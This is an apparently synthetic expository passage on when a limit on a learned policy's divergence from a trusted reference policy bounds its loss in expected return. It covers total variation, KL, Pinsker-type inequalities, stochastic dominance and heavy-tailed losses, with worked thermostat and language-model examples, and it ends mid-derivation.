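# When a Limit on Policy Divergence Limits the Loss in Outcomes

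## Policies, outcomes and ways to measure closeness

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error: the system acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the system's behaviour to collect more reward. The system's policy is the rule that gives each action its probability in each situation. Training often starts from a policy that people already trust, called the reference policy, such as a controller that has run a robot without accidents, or a language model (a program that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time) that already follows instructions acceptably. Developers commonly limit how far the new policy may move from the reference policy, in the hope that a policy that behaves almost the same way cannot do much worse. This can be proved under some conditions but fails under others, depending on how closeness is measured, how large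 the rewards can get and how long the task runs.

### From a policy to a distribution over episodes

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the vocabulary with a thermostat with a target of 70°F. The state is the current room temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within 2° of the target and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run of states and actions from start to finish. It is also called a trajectory or rollout (OpenAI's *Part 1*, a beginner's guide to the field's terms). The horizon, T, is the number of steps in an episode, and the return is the total reward over the episode.

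Some tasks have no natural end, and a sum of endless rewards may be infinite. Researchers then discount rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. This sum is called the effective horizon, and it roughly counts the steps that matter. Researchers usually don't discount rewards when training language models.

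A policy alone does not settle what happens. The environment supplies the starting state and, after each action, the next state. For the thermostat the environment is the physics of the room, over which the policy has no say. The probability of a whole episode under a policy π is a product of both kinds of factor:

$$\Pr(\text{episode}) = q(s_0)\times\big[\pi(a_0\mid s_0)\,w(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\big]\times\cdots\times\big[\pi(a_{T-1}\mid s_{T-1})\,w(s_T\mid s_{T-1},a_{T-1})\big]$$

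Here q(s₀) is the probability of the starting state, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and w(s′|s,a) is the probability that the environment then moves to state s′. Each pair of square brackets contains the terms for one step.

In a two-step version of the thermostat, the room starts at 66°F. An hour of heating raises the temperature by 2°, an hour without heating lowers it by 2°, and the reward arrives after each hour. The reference policy turns the heater on with probability 0.9 in every state, and the learned policy does so with probability 0.7.

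| Heater in hours 1 and 2 | Temperatures | Return | Probability under the reference | Probability under the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | 68°, 70° | 2 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| on, off | 68°, 66° | 1 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| off, on | 64°, 66° | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| off, off | 64°, 62° | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The expected return of a policy π, written J(π), is the average of its possible returns, weighted by their probabilities. It is 1.71 for the reference and 1.19 for the learned policy. The outcome loss is the expected return of the reference minus that of the learned policy, which here is 0.52. A negative outcome loss means the learned policy is better.

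This room is deterministic. Random draughts would split each row into several, but the environment's factors would be the same under both policies. Dividing an episode's probability under the learned policy by its probability under the reference cancels those factors and leaves only the policies' own, so comparing the two policies' episodes does not require a model of the room. Most of the theory depends on this cancellation.

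Language models fit the scheme in two ways. In the usual set-up for training on human preferences, as Lambert describes it, the prompt is the state and the entire completion is a single action, so an episode has one step. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats every token as an action and the prompt plus the text so far as the state, so T is the length of the response. A "per-step" limit can therefore apply to a whole answer or to a single token, and it helps to know which before comparing two papers' numbers.

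### Four measures of difference

Suppose that, for a single thermostat decision, the reference policy gives "on" a probability of 0.9 and "off" a probability of 0.1, while the learned policy gives them 0.7 and 0.3. Dividing the learned policy's probabilities by the reference's gives a ratio of about 0.78 for "on" and 3 for "off". If the policies were identical, both ratios would be 1. The four measures below summarize in different ways how far the ratios are from 1.

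Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Here the event is "the heater is off", and TV is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. TV also equals half the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of each action, so it can be calculated without searching through events when there are more than two actions. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that share no outcome.

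The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected logarithm of the ratio of the first distribution's probability to the second's, with the expectation taken under the first. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.154 nats with the learned policy first, and 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116 nats with the reference first.

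The chi-square divergence is the variance of the ratio under the reference: 0.9 × (0.78 − 1)² + 0.1 × (3 − 1)² ≈ 0.444. Squaring makes it far more sensitive than TV to an action whose probability has grown several-fold. Here, nine tenths of the total comes from "off", which the reference seldom takes.

A ratio cap is a number C such that the learned policy never makes anything more than C times as likely as the reference does. The smallest valid cap here is 3. The logarithm of the smallest valid cap is the Rényi divergence of infinite order, which belongs to a family of measures that also contains KL (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012, *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*).

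Two more pairs of policies show how sharply the measures can disagree.

| Reference (on, off) | Learned (on, off) | TV | KL, learned first | KL, reference first | Chi-square | Smallest ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.154 | 0.116 | 0.444 | 3 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.105 | infinite | 0.111 | 1.11 |
| 1, 0 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01 | infinite | 0.010 | infinite | none |

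In the second row, the learned policy never takes an action that the reference sometimes takes, so KL with the reference first is infinite. In the third row, the learned policy sometimes takes an action that the reference never takes, so KL is infinite with the learned policy first instead. Both results follow from the convention, which Gibbs and Su (2002) set out in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, that p log(p/0) is infinite for any positive p. A finite KL with the learned policy first therefore rules out every action to which the reference gives probability zero, which is a reason to use that direction when novel behaviour is the concern.

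The third row has the smallest TV of the three, even though its KL divergence is infinite. Sason and Verdú (2015) note in *f-Divergence Inequalities* that, in general, two distributions can be arbitrarily close in TV while their KL divergence is arbitrarily high. Whether the infinite KL divergence overstates the danger depends on how much the unfamiliar action can reduce reward. If it can reduce reward by at most 1 unit, taking it one time in a hundred lowers the average by at most 0.01, and TV is the better guide. If the possible reduction has no limit, a TV of 0.01 does not limit the average loss.

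A ratio cap limits the chi-square divergence, which limits KL with the learned policy first, which in turn limits TV by Pinsker's inequality. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the Rényi divergence increases with its order, so this KL is at most ln(1 + chi-square), which is at most ln C. In the first row of the table, the three values are 0.154, 0.368 and 1.099. None of the converses holds in general, and a ratio cap does not limit KL with the reference first, as the second row shows.

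Qi and colleagues illustrate the gap between ratio and TV with an example from language models. Raising a rare token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 multiplies it by 100 but moves only about a thousandth of the total probability. Lowering a dominant token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 0.19, yet that token's ratio is 0.81. Proximal policy optimisation, the standard algorithm for training language models by reinforcement learning, checks only the sampled token's ratio, and with a common setting it would allow the second change. A cap on every token's ratio would not, because the other tokens' combined probability rises from 0.01 to 0.20, so at least one of them becomes at least 20 times as likely.

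Conventions vary by author. Sason and Verdú define total variation as twice the quantity used here, so theirs runs from 0 to 2. Gibbs and Su warn that the order of the arguments in chi-square varies. The order also varies for KL. Lambert reports that penalties in language-model fine-tuning put the learned policy first. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), whose method improves a policy through a series of limited updates, puts the old policy first. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) builds on that method but puts the new policy first.

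### Where to measure, and over what to average

Each of these measures compares two probability distributions. For a pair of policies, these can be distributions over actions or over whole episodes. A step-level comparison uses the two policies' action probabilities in a single state. A step-level limit can apply to the largest divergence in any state, or to the average over states, with each state weighted by how often a policy reaches it. Those weights form the policy's visitation distribution, which gives later visits less weight when rewards are discounted. An episode-level comparison uses the two policies' probabilities for whole episodes, such as the two columns in the two-hour example.

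The levels give different numbers for the same policies. In every state of the two-hour example, the TV is 0.2, the KL with the learned policy first is 0.154, the chi-square is 0.444 and the cap is 3. Over whole episodes, they are 0.32, 0.307, 1.09 and 9. The KL exactly doubles before rounding, an instance of a rule that *Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves for generated text: the KL between two distributions over sequences equals the expected sum of the token-level KLs, along sequences drawn from the first distribution. The cap is 9 because the caps for the two hours multiply. The gap between the per-state and whole-episode numbers grows with episode length, and *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that many small deviations in a row can take a response far from anything the original policy would have produced.

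The choice between averages and worst cases matters as much. The guarantee that Schulman and colleagues prove requires a limit on the largest KL in any state. Enforcing a separate constraint for every state is impractical, so their working algorithm limits the average KL over the states that the old policy visits. The two kinds of limit performed similarly in their experiments. But the proof does not cover the average, and no formula can convert a limit on the average KL into a limit on the largest. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) show why in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose two policies agree everywhere except in one context, which comes up with probability p and where their KL is 1. The KL over whole sequences is then p, which can be arbitrarily small while the largest KL stays at 1.

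An average also depends on which policy's visits supply the weights. Suppose the learned thermostat lets the room fall to 50°F, a temperature that never occurs under the reference. An average over the reference's visits gives that state zero weight, whatever the learned policy does there. An average over the learned policy's visits weights the state by how often that policy reaches it, but estimating this average directly requires running the learned policy, which one may have wanted to check before running. A maximum over all states includes the cold room even if no one has observed it, but it also includes many states that neither policy will ever reach.

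### At most this much worse, or no worse

Theorems about close policies give either a loss bound or a stronger improvement guarantee. A loss bound guarantees that the learned policy is worse than the reference by at most a stated amount, J(reference) − J(learned) ≤ ε. An improvement guarantee states that the learned policy is at least as good as the old one, J(learned) ≥ J(old). A loss bound is vacuous if no policy could violate it. Returns in the two-hour example lie between 0 and 2, so a bound of 3 is vacuous because the loss can never exceed 2.

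Closeness alone can be enough to bound the loss from a new policy, but not to guarantee an improvement. For example, two learned thermostats that heat with probabilities 0.91 and 0.89 are both at a TV of 0.01 from the reference in every state. The first has an expected return of about 1.738, which is 0.028 more than the reference, and the second has 1.682, which is 0.028 less. Any limit on TV that allows the first also allows the second, so a proof of improvement needs information about rewards as well. In the usual argument, which Li and colleagues follow, one estimates the new policy's gain from data that the old policy generated, and uses the divergence to bound the error of that estimate. If the estimated gain is larger than the greatest possible error, the new policy is better.

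That condition is demanding, and researchers often accept a weaker one. Achiam and colleagues derive an update that never lowers expected return, but they don't recommend it in practice because it would permit only very small steps when the discount factor is close to 1. They recommend a version that takes larger steps and has a bound on the loss from each update.

A result's name does not always show whether it guarantees improvement or only bounds the loss. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) studies how to train a policy from a fixed dataset without further access to the environment. In that line of work, the reference policy is called the baseline. The paper's stated aim is a policy that performs at least as well as the baseline, but its formal criterion allows the policy to be worse by a margin ζ, and by more than ζ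 with a small probability. When ζ is positive, such a result is a loss bound that holds with high probability, even though the literature calls it "safe policy improvement".

Saying that a learned policy "stays close" to a trusted one is therefore too vague to establish either guarantee. Which of the two follows depends on which divergence is limited, at what level it is measured, and whether the limit applies to the average or the maximum. The proof also requires assumptions about the rewards and the horizon.

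## From a limit on divergence to a limit on expected loss

If every return lies in a known range, a limit on the TV between two policies' distributions over episodes also limits the loss in expected return. A limit on KL is enough too, because KL limits TV. Both divergences compare the probabilities of whole episodes, and for a language model that earns one reward per answer, an episode is a whole answer. If the limit applies to each step's divergence instead, limiting the loss also requires accounting for the number of steps in an episode.

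### The range of returns times TV

Suppose that no return is below m or above M, as with a test scored from 0 to 100. Let P(e) and Q(e) be the probabilities of episode e under the reference and the learned policy, and let G(e) be its return. The outcome loss is

$$J(\text{reference})-J(\text{learned})=\sum_{e}\big[P(e)-Q(e)\big]\,G(e).$$

The learned policy makes some episodes less likely than the reference does, and others more likely. Each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so the total decrease equals the total increase, and both equal TV. The episodes that became less likely contribute at most M × TV to the sum, because none of them returns more than M. The episodes that became more likely have a negative factor in front of their returns. They contribute at most −m × TV, because each returns at least m. Adding the two contributions gives

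$$J(\text{reference})-J(\text{learned})\le (M-m)\times \mathrm{TV}.$$

Swapping the policies gives the same limit on how much the learned policy can gain.

In the two-hour thermostat example, the TV over episodes is 0.32 and returns run from 0 to 2, so the loss can be at most 0.64. The learned policy moves 0.12 of probability from the episode that returns 2 to episodes that return 1, and another 0.20 to episodes that return 0, so the actual loss is 0.12 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 = 0.52. The bound is higher because it covers the case where the whole 0.32 moves to episodes that return 0.

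The inequality also follows from an equivalent description of TV that Gibbs and Su give. If we take one random draw from each distribution and may correlate the draws in any way, TV is the smallest possible probability that they differ. We can therefore imagine running both policies side by side so that they produce the same episode with probability 1 − TV. The loss is zero when the episodes are the same and at most M − m when they differ.

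Many papers write the inequality with a factor of 2, which can make their bounds look different. Li and colleagues limit the difference between a function's two averages to 2 × max|f| × TV, where max|f| is the largest absolute value the function takes. This bound equals the range times TV for a reward between −1 and 1, but is twice as large as necessary for a reward between 0 and 1. Subtracting ½ from every reward in the second case removes the extra factor of 2, because max|f| falls to ½ while the difference between the policies' average rewards stays the same.

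The comparison can leave out anything that has no effect on the return. If two language models reach the same final answers through differently worded reasoning, the TV between their full responses can be close to 1, even though a grader that checks only final answers gives both the same average score. For this reason, *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026), which bounds how much a model's expected reward can differ between versions of the same task, measures closeness on the final answers. That works only if the reward depends on the extracted answer alone, so if the grader also scores the reasoning, the comparison has to cover the reasoning too.

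### From KL to TV

Algorithms usually limit KL instead of TV. Pinsker's inequality connects them:

$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad J(\text{reference})-J(\text{learned})\le (M-m)\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, presents a short proof. Take any event, and let p be its probability under the first distribution and q its probability under the second. If "event" and "no event" are the only two outcomes, the KL divergence equals an integral that is easy to bound:

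$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}=\int_q^p\frac{p-x}{x(1-x)}\,dx\;\ge\;4\int_q^p(p-x)\,dx=2(p-q)^2.$$

The inequality holds because x(1−x) is never more than 1/4. Merging outcomes never increases KL (the data-processing inequality), so the KL between the full distributions is also at least 2(p−q)². For the event whose probabilities under the two distributions differ most, |p−q| is the TV, so KL ≥ 2 TV², which rearranges to Pinsker's inequality. Pinsker's own version was weaker, and Canonne credits Kullback, Csiszár and Kemperman with independently finding the best constant.

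Suppose the KL between two policies' answers is 0.02 and answers score from 0 to 100. Then TV is at most √0.01 = 0.1, and the learned policy loses at most 10 points on average. If the reference averages 70, the learned policy averages at least 60. Because of the square root, lowering the limit on the loss tenfold, to 1 point, requires a KL a hundred times smaller, at most 0.0002.

TV is the same whichever policy comes first, so either direction of KL can be used to bound the loss, and the smaller one gives the tighter bound. Over the thermostat's episodes, KL is 0.307 with the learned policy first and 0.233 with the reference first. These values give loss bounds of 0.78 and 0.68, while TV itself gives 0.64.

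For language models, KL also varies from prompt to prompt. *TMS* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method, applies Pinsker's inequality to each prompt and then averages. Because the square root is concave, the average of the roots is at most the root of the average, so the bound needs only the average KL. For scores between −1 and 1, a model's mean score can change by at most √(2 × average KL). Both models face the same prompts, so there is no need to choose which policy's visits weight the average. Achiam and colleagues used the same two steps to restate their bounds on return and cost in terms of KL, but they averaged over states.

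An average KL of 0.02 could also come from a KL of 2 on one prompt in a hundred and identical behaviour on the rest. The overall loss is then at most 1 point out of 100, but the learned policy might lose most of its score on that prompt.

### Where the bounds are tight and where they are loose

The range-times-TV bound is exact for a task that is either passed or failed, if TV is measured between the distributions of results. If the pass rate falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the TV is 0.1 and the expected score falls by 10 points out of 100. With more than two possible scores, the bound is exact when the learned policy moves probability only from the best score to the worst. It is loose when probability moves between outcomes of similar value, as when a model rephrases its answers. The bound also doesn't account for the reference policy's average score. If that average is 5 points out of 100, the loss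 cannot exceed 5 points, however large the TV is.

Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact when the divergence is small and the event has a probability near ½, because the proof replaces x(1−x) with 1/4, and the two are then close. Suppose the reference policy passes a test 50 per cent of the time and the learned policy 40 per cent. The KL with the learned policy first is 0.0201, so Pinsker's inequality limits the loss to 10.03 points, and the actual loss is 10. The 10-point limit in the earlier example is therefore close to the best limit provable from KL and the range alone. Canonne compares a fair coin with a slightly biased one to show that no smaller constant would work in general.

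Pinsker's inequality is looser when failures are rare. If the reference fails 1 per cent of the time and the learned policy 11 per cent, the loss is again 10 points, but KL with the learned policy first is now 0.169, and the inequality gives a limit of 29 points. This limit is nearly three times the actual loss because x(1−x) is far below 1/4 over most of the range from 0.01 to 0.11.

The tightness of Pinsker's inequality also depends on how the difference is spread over outcomes. Li and colleagues describe the inequality as tight when two models' probabilities differ evenly across the vocabulary, and loose when the difference sits on a few tokens. An example from Gibbs and Su fits this. They compare two distributions with a uniform distribution over ten outcomes. One spreads its probability evenly over five outcomes, and the other puts 0.6 on a single outcome and 0.1 on each of four more.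 Both are at a TV of 0.5 from uniform, but their KL divergences are 0.693 and 1.075, so Pinsker's inequality limits the TV to at most 0.59 in the even case and 0.73 in the concentrated one.

When KL is infinite, the range-times-TV bound still applies to bounded returns, but KL no longer gives a useful limit on TV. An infinite KL also matters when the training objective contains a KL penalty, because a small TV then does not ensure a similar score on the objective. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) deals with this by assuming a limit on probability ratios, which it describes as common in theoretical work on learning from human feedback.

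### When KL is large

At a KL of 2, Pinsker's limit on TV reaches 1, which is true of any two distributions. From there on the resulting loss bound is vacuous. Pinsker's inequality can't even establish that two policies with a KL of 2.01 have anything in common, although any finite KL implies some overlap. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality repairs this:

$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

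The right-hand side stays below 1 for every finite KL. One of the proofs in Canonne's note adds up the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome to get the distributions' overlap, 1 − TV, and adds up the larger to get 1 + TV. The product of these sums, 1 − TV², is at least (Σ√(PQ))² by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. That square is at least e^(−KL) because the logarithm is concave. Rearranging 1 − TV² ≥ e^(−KL) gives the bound.

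*On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound* (Koolen, 2020) derives the best possible limit on TV for each value of KL. Like the proof of Pinsker's inequality, the derivation reduces the problem to two outcomes, which leaves a one-dimensional minimisation that a computer can solve. The last column below lists the resulting limits. Multiplying any entry by 100 gives the largest loss on a 0 to 100 scale.

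| KL | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Best possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.627 | 0.486 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.795 | 0.664 |
| 2 | 1 (vacuous) | 0.930 | 0.865 |
| 5 | 1.58 (vacuous) | 0.997 | 0.993 |

Pinsker's inequality is tighter for small divergences, though Canonne shows that Bretagnolle–Huber is never looser by more than a factor of √2. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) reports that Bretagnolle–Huber becomes tighter at a KL of about 1.6. Both inequalities always hold, so one can use whichever gives the smaller value. Vajda's inequality, which Canonne also quotes, is always tighter than Bretagnolle–Huber and limits TV to about 0.90 at a KL of 2. But it bounds KL in terms of TV, and solving it for TV requires a numerical search.

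Some papers use a weaker form, TV ≤ 1 − ½e^(−KL), which Canonne traces to a textbook by Tsybakov. It is also never vacuous, but it approaches ½ instead of 0 as the policies become identical, so it is useless for small divergences. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026) takes the smaller of this bound and Pinsker's, which is Pinsker's until KL reaches about 1.63. The combined bound held in all of the paper's simulations, as its proof guarantees, but at small KL it was about ten times larger than necessary.

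At these levels of divergence, even a non-vacuous guarantee is of little practical use, because it only limits the loss to 93 points out of 100. No sharper inequality between KL and TV can do much better. Suppose the reference fails in only one way, with probability e^(−2), or about 13.5 per cent, and the learned policy always fails in that way. The KL with the learned policy as its first argument is exactly 2, and the pass rate has fallen from 86.5 per cent to zero. The KL over whole responses adds up token by token, so long answers can reach this range even when each token's distribution has changed little.

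### The probability of any event

TV also limits changes in the whole distribution of outcomes. By definition, no event's probability can differ between the policies by more than TV. The event might be that a robot falls over, that an answer contains a private address or that the return is below some threshold. For any threshold c,

$$\Pr(\text{return}<c\mid\text{learned})\le \Pr(\text{return}<c\mid\text{reference})+\mathrm{TV}.$$

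This holds even if returns are unbounded, because it doesn't depend on their size. Gibbs and Su define the Kolmogorov distance as the largest such difference over all thresholds. It is at most TV, and it stays the same if the scale of returns is stretched or squeezed without changing their order. An average can change when the scale does, which is why the loss bound had to include the range.

The threshold inequality also bounds percentiles. At a TV of 0.1, the learned policy's median return is at least the 40th percentile of the reference's returns. The mean could still be far lower if the few bad episodes are bad enough. A KL limit may not bound the mean either when rewards are heavy-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes that the mean reward can then be arbitrarily large even if the KL is arbitrarily small. The same is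 true of the mean loss when losses are heavy-tailed.

The additive form of the guarantee is a serious weakness when disasters are rare. If the reference policy causes an accident in one of every thousand episodes and the TV distance is 0.01, the learned policy may cause accidents in as many as eleven of every thousand. Accidents would then be eleven times as common, although their probability would have risen by only one percentage point.

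A KL limit with the learned policy first can limit the accident rate more tightly if it is not converted to TV. Skipping the last step in the proof of Pinsker's inequality keeps the exact two-outcome formula. If q is the accident rate under the reference, the learned policy's rate p must satisfy p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)) ≤ KL. With a KL of 0.02 and a reference rate of 1 per cent, p can be at most about 3.6 per cent, whereas Pinsker's inequality allows 11 per cent. With a reference rate of 0.1 per cent, p can be at most about 1.25 per cent. That is still a twelvefold increase, so a small KL does not guarantee that a very rare accident will stay that rare.

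### Closeness does not mean dominance

Someone who replaces a trusted policy may want more than a similar average return. They could require first-order stochastic dominance, which means that the learned policy is at least as likely as the reference to reach any given return threshold. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe et al., 2026) gives an equivalent condition that everyone who prefers more to less, however they weigh different returns, finds the dominant option at least as good on average. Dominance therefore implies a mean return at least as high as the reference's, though a policy can have a higher mean without being dominant.

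Suppose a task has a disaster worth −10, a neutral result worth 0 and a success worth 1.

| Return | Reference | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The learned policy has the higher mean and succeeds more often, but it doubles the probability of disaster. Its return is at least 1 with probability 0.65, compared with 0.50 for the reference policy, and at least 0 with probability 0.98, compared with 0.99, so neither policy dominates the other. Which is better depends on how bad the disaster is. If the disaster should be valued below −15, the reference policy has the higher mean.

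The policies are fairly close. The TV is 0.16, and the KL with the learned policy first is 0.054. Keeping only a tenth of each change reduces the TV to 0.016 but still raises the probability of disaster from 0.01 to 0.011. Any positive limit on TV leaves room to move a little probability from a better outcome to the worst one, unless the reference already gets the worst outcome every time. A limit on TV does guarantee dominance with some slack. For every threshold, the learned policy's probability of reaching it is lower than the reference's by at most the TV. With the full changes, the largest shortfall is 0.01.

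The example has three possible returns because first-order dominance can rank any two distributions over only two outcomes, as *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) explains. On a pass-or-fail task, for instance, a learned policy with a higher pass rate than the reference dominates it. With three or more outcomes, one part of the distribution can improve while another gets worse.

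A policy can also dominate the reference without being close to it. On this task, a policy that always earns 1 dominates the reference at a TV of 0.5. A policy that always earned 2, which the reference never does, would dominate it at a TV of 1, and the KL with the learned policy as its first argument would be infinite. A tight limit on divergence would rule out both policies while allowing one that makes disasters slightly more common.

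*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) treats closeness and dominance as separate requirements in fine-tuning a language model. It keeps the usual KL penalty and adds a constraint on the distribution of a cost that a second model assigns to harmful answers. The constraint compares the reference policy's costs with the learned policy's at each percentile, adds up the gaps where the learned policy's cost is lower, and requires the total to reach a set amount. This encourages dominance but does not guarantee it, because the total leaves out percentiles where the learned policy's cost is higher. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also does not enforce dominance. It calls dominance a strong requirement that is typically hard to enforce directly during learning, and penalises violations instead.

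Chittepu and colleagues tested seven versions of their constraint, which weight the percentiles differently, on a 3-billion-parameter model. The reference model gave safe answers 55 per cent of the time, as judged by the cost model used in training. An earlier method that constrains only the average cost reached 93 per cent, and the seven versions ranged from 88 to 97 per cent, with five above 93. On prompts from a separate safety benchmark, with another language model as judge, all seven clearly beat the reference, and five won more comparisons than they lost against the earlier method. Several of the margins over the earlier method were small next to the variation between training runs, so that advantage is less certain than the gain over the reference.

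The crossing in the three-outcome example also occurred in practice with one of the seven versions, which gave weight only to the highest-cost answers. Its average cost was lower than the earlier method's among those answers but higher overall, so neither model's cost distribution can dominate the other's.

Measured outcomes can also show directly that dominance fails. Arnold and colleagues construct a test that stays valid however often one checks the results as they accumulate, provided that successive pairs of outcomes are independent and come from the same distribution. To apply it to policies, one would test the hypothesis that the learned policy dominates the reference. Rejecting that hypothesis is evidence that the reference does better at some threshold, even if the learned policy has the higher mean.

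## Why the loss must be bounded or have thin tails

Multiplying a divergence by the range of returns gives a bound only if the returns have a known range. Without a known range, a KL limit can still bound the expected loss, but only if very large losses are rare enough under the reference policy. Let L be the loss in one episode, defined as the negative of the return. The outcome loss is the increase in expected L when the learned policy replaces the reference.

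### A rare disaster

Suppose that an episode normally costs nothing but that a disaster costs 1,000,000. The disaster happens in one episode in a million under the reference policy and in one in a thousand under the learned policy. With the learned policy first, the KL divergence is

$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.000001}+0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{0.999999}\approx 0.0069-0.0010=0.0059.$$

The expected loss rises from 1 to 1,000. On a test scored from 0 to 100, Pinsker's inequality would limit the loss at the same KL to 5.4 points.

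KL stays small because it includes only the logarithm of the thousandfold ratio, about 6.9, multiplied by 0.001. The expected loss includes the full loss from the disaster, multiplied by the same 0.001. KL is also small with the reference policy first, at only about 0.001.

The range-times-TV bound still holds here and is exact, at 1,000,000 × 0.000999 = 999. But it relies on knowing that no disaster can cause a loss of more than a million. In the next table, the disaster gets larger and rarer, and the learned policy's probability of disaster is always the square root of the reference policy's.

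| Cost of disaster | Probability under the reference | Probability under the learned policy | KL, learned first | Expected loss, reference | Expected loss, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 0.0059 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 0.000013 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.00000002 | 1 | 1,000,000,000 |

KL falls towards zero while the expected loss grows without limit. Each row has its own reference policy, but the same can happen with a single reference policy and an infinite list of disasters. Suppose disaster k causes a loss of 10^(6k) and has probability 2^(−k) × 10^(−6k) under the reference. The reference's expected loss is then ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which is 1. A learned policy could raise the probability of disaster k to 10^(−3k), for an expected loss of at least 10^(3k). For large enough k, this change stays within any KL limit above zero, so no such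 limit bounds the expected loss in general.

### The worst case at a given KL

For a particular reference policy, one can calculate exactly how high the expected loss can go. If the KL with the learned policy first is at most κ, the highest possible expected loss is

$$\min_{t>0}\ \frac{\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{tL}\big]+\kappa}{t}.$$

This follows from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, a standard identity that relates KL to exponential averages. To derive it, pick any t > 0, multiply each episode's probability under the reference by e^(tL), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The result is a "tilted" distribution that favours costly episodes. Substituting it into the definition of KL gives

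$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{learned},\text{tilted})=\mathrm{KL}(\text{learned},\text{ref})-t\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{learned}}[L]+\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{tL}\big].$$

The left-hand side is never negative, so the learned policy's expected loss is at most (log E_ref[e^(tL)] + κ)/t. This holds for every t, so the t that minimizes this expression gives the tightest bound. A learned policy that matches the tilted distribution at a KL of exactly κ attains this minimum, so no better bound exists.

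The first term in the numerator is an average over the reference's episodes that gives large losses exponentially more weight. When divided by t, this term approaches the ordinary average loss as t shrinks. The other part, κ/t, allows for the change of policy and shrinks as t grows. The best t, which balances the two parts, is about 0.0000069 in the first disaster example. The formula then gives 1,000, so no policy with that KL could have done worse. If κ is large enough to let the learned policy cause the largest possible loss every time, the formula's lowest value is approached as t grows without limit and equals that loss.

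A loss L is heavy-tailed if the average of e^(tL) is infinite for every t > 0. This happens when the probability of a loss above x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx), as it does for power-law and lognormal distributions. The bound is then infinite for every t, so its minimum over t is also infinite.

Even an arbitrarily small KL limit around such a reference admits distributions with an infinite mean, as Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) show in *What's in a ball?*, so the infinity is not an artefact of the proof. The size of the limit doesn't matter because any policy with infinite expected loss but finite KL from the reference can be mixed with the reference. If the mixture follows that policy in a fraction ε of episodes and the reference in the rest, its KL is at most ε times the original, because KL is convex, yet its expected loss is still infinite. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving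 Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) reports the same problem for other divergences that grow like KL when probability ratios are large.

*Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) shows that, for a power-law reference, the worst-case probability of a loss above x eventually falls only in proportion to 1/log x. At that rate, the probability of exceeding a million is still half that of exceeding a thousand.

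Exponential tails are the boundary case. If the loss under the reference policy has an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average of e^(tL) is finite for t below 1. The highest possible expected loss is about 1.21 when the KL limit κ is 0.02 and about 4.5 when κ is 2. Whenever the average is finite for some positive t, the highest possible expected loss approaches the reference policy's expected loss as κ approaches zero, so a tight enough KL limit can keep any increase in expected loss small.

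### The sub-Gaussian bound

The formula becomes simple when the tails are as thin as a normal distribution's. A loss with mean μ under the reference is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if log E_ref[e^(t(L−μ))] ≤ σ²t²/2 for every t. For a normal distribution this is an equality, with σ the standard deviation. Substituting it into the worst-case formula gives

$$\text{extra expected loss}\ \le\ \min_{t>0}\Big(\frac{\sigma^2 t}{2}+\frac{\kappa}{t}\Big)=\sigma\sqrt{2\kappa},$$

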